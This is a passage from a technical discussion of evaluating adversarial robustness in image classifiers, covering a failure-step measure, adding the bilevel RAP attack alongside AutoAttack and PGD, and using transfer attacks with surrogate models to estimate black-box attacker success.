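Durgule found that the step at which the model first fails separates the models most clearly. This measure has a built-in advantage, because the share of images that survive all 20 steps is nearly the same as robust accuracy. Based on the accuracies in the table, about 85% of correctly classified images survive a budget of 0.1 on one adversarially trained model and 89% on the other, so even this measure can't separate those two by much. The study gives a reason not to infer robustness from the path, but it used only one small network and one dataset, so it doesn't show how often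 the path would be misleading.

### Adding a bilevel attack to the evaluation

In a white-box evaluation, RAP can help only by improving an imperfect search, and an evaluator can test whether it does. Suppose AutoAttack leaves a model correct on 500 of 1,000 images, and RAP, run on the same model, fools it on ten of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 49%, even if RAP has a low success rate overall. If PGD restarts with the same number of gradient computations find the same ten errors, the inner perturbation wasn't needed. If they don't, the ten images are worth studying, because something about the model's loss makes ordinary searches fail.

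A two-level attack is easier to justify when the defence itself optimises a correction for each image. The inner problem is then part of the defence, so an adaptive attack has to account for it in some way.

Transfer attacks such as RAP and BMAT can also be used to estimate how often an attacker would succeed against a service whose gradients they can't compute. A white-box test is too pessimistic for this estimate. The evaluator should use several kinds of surrogate and give each attack the same amount of computation. The result applies only to such attackers and the surrogates tested. It can't replace a measurement of robust accuracy, because an attacker who obtains the weights, or a surrogate closer to the target model, may do far better.
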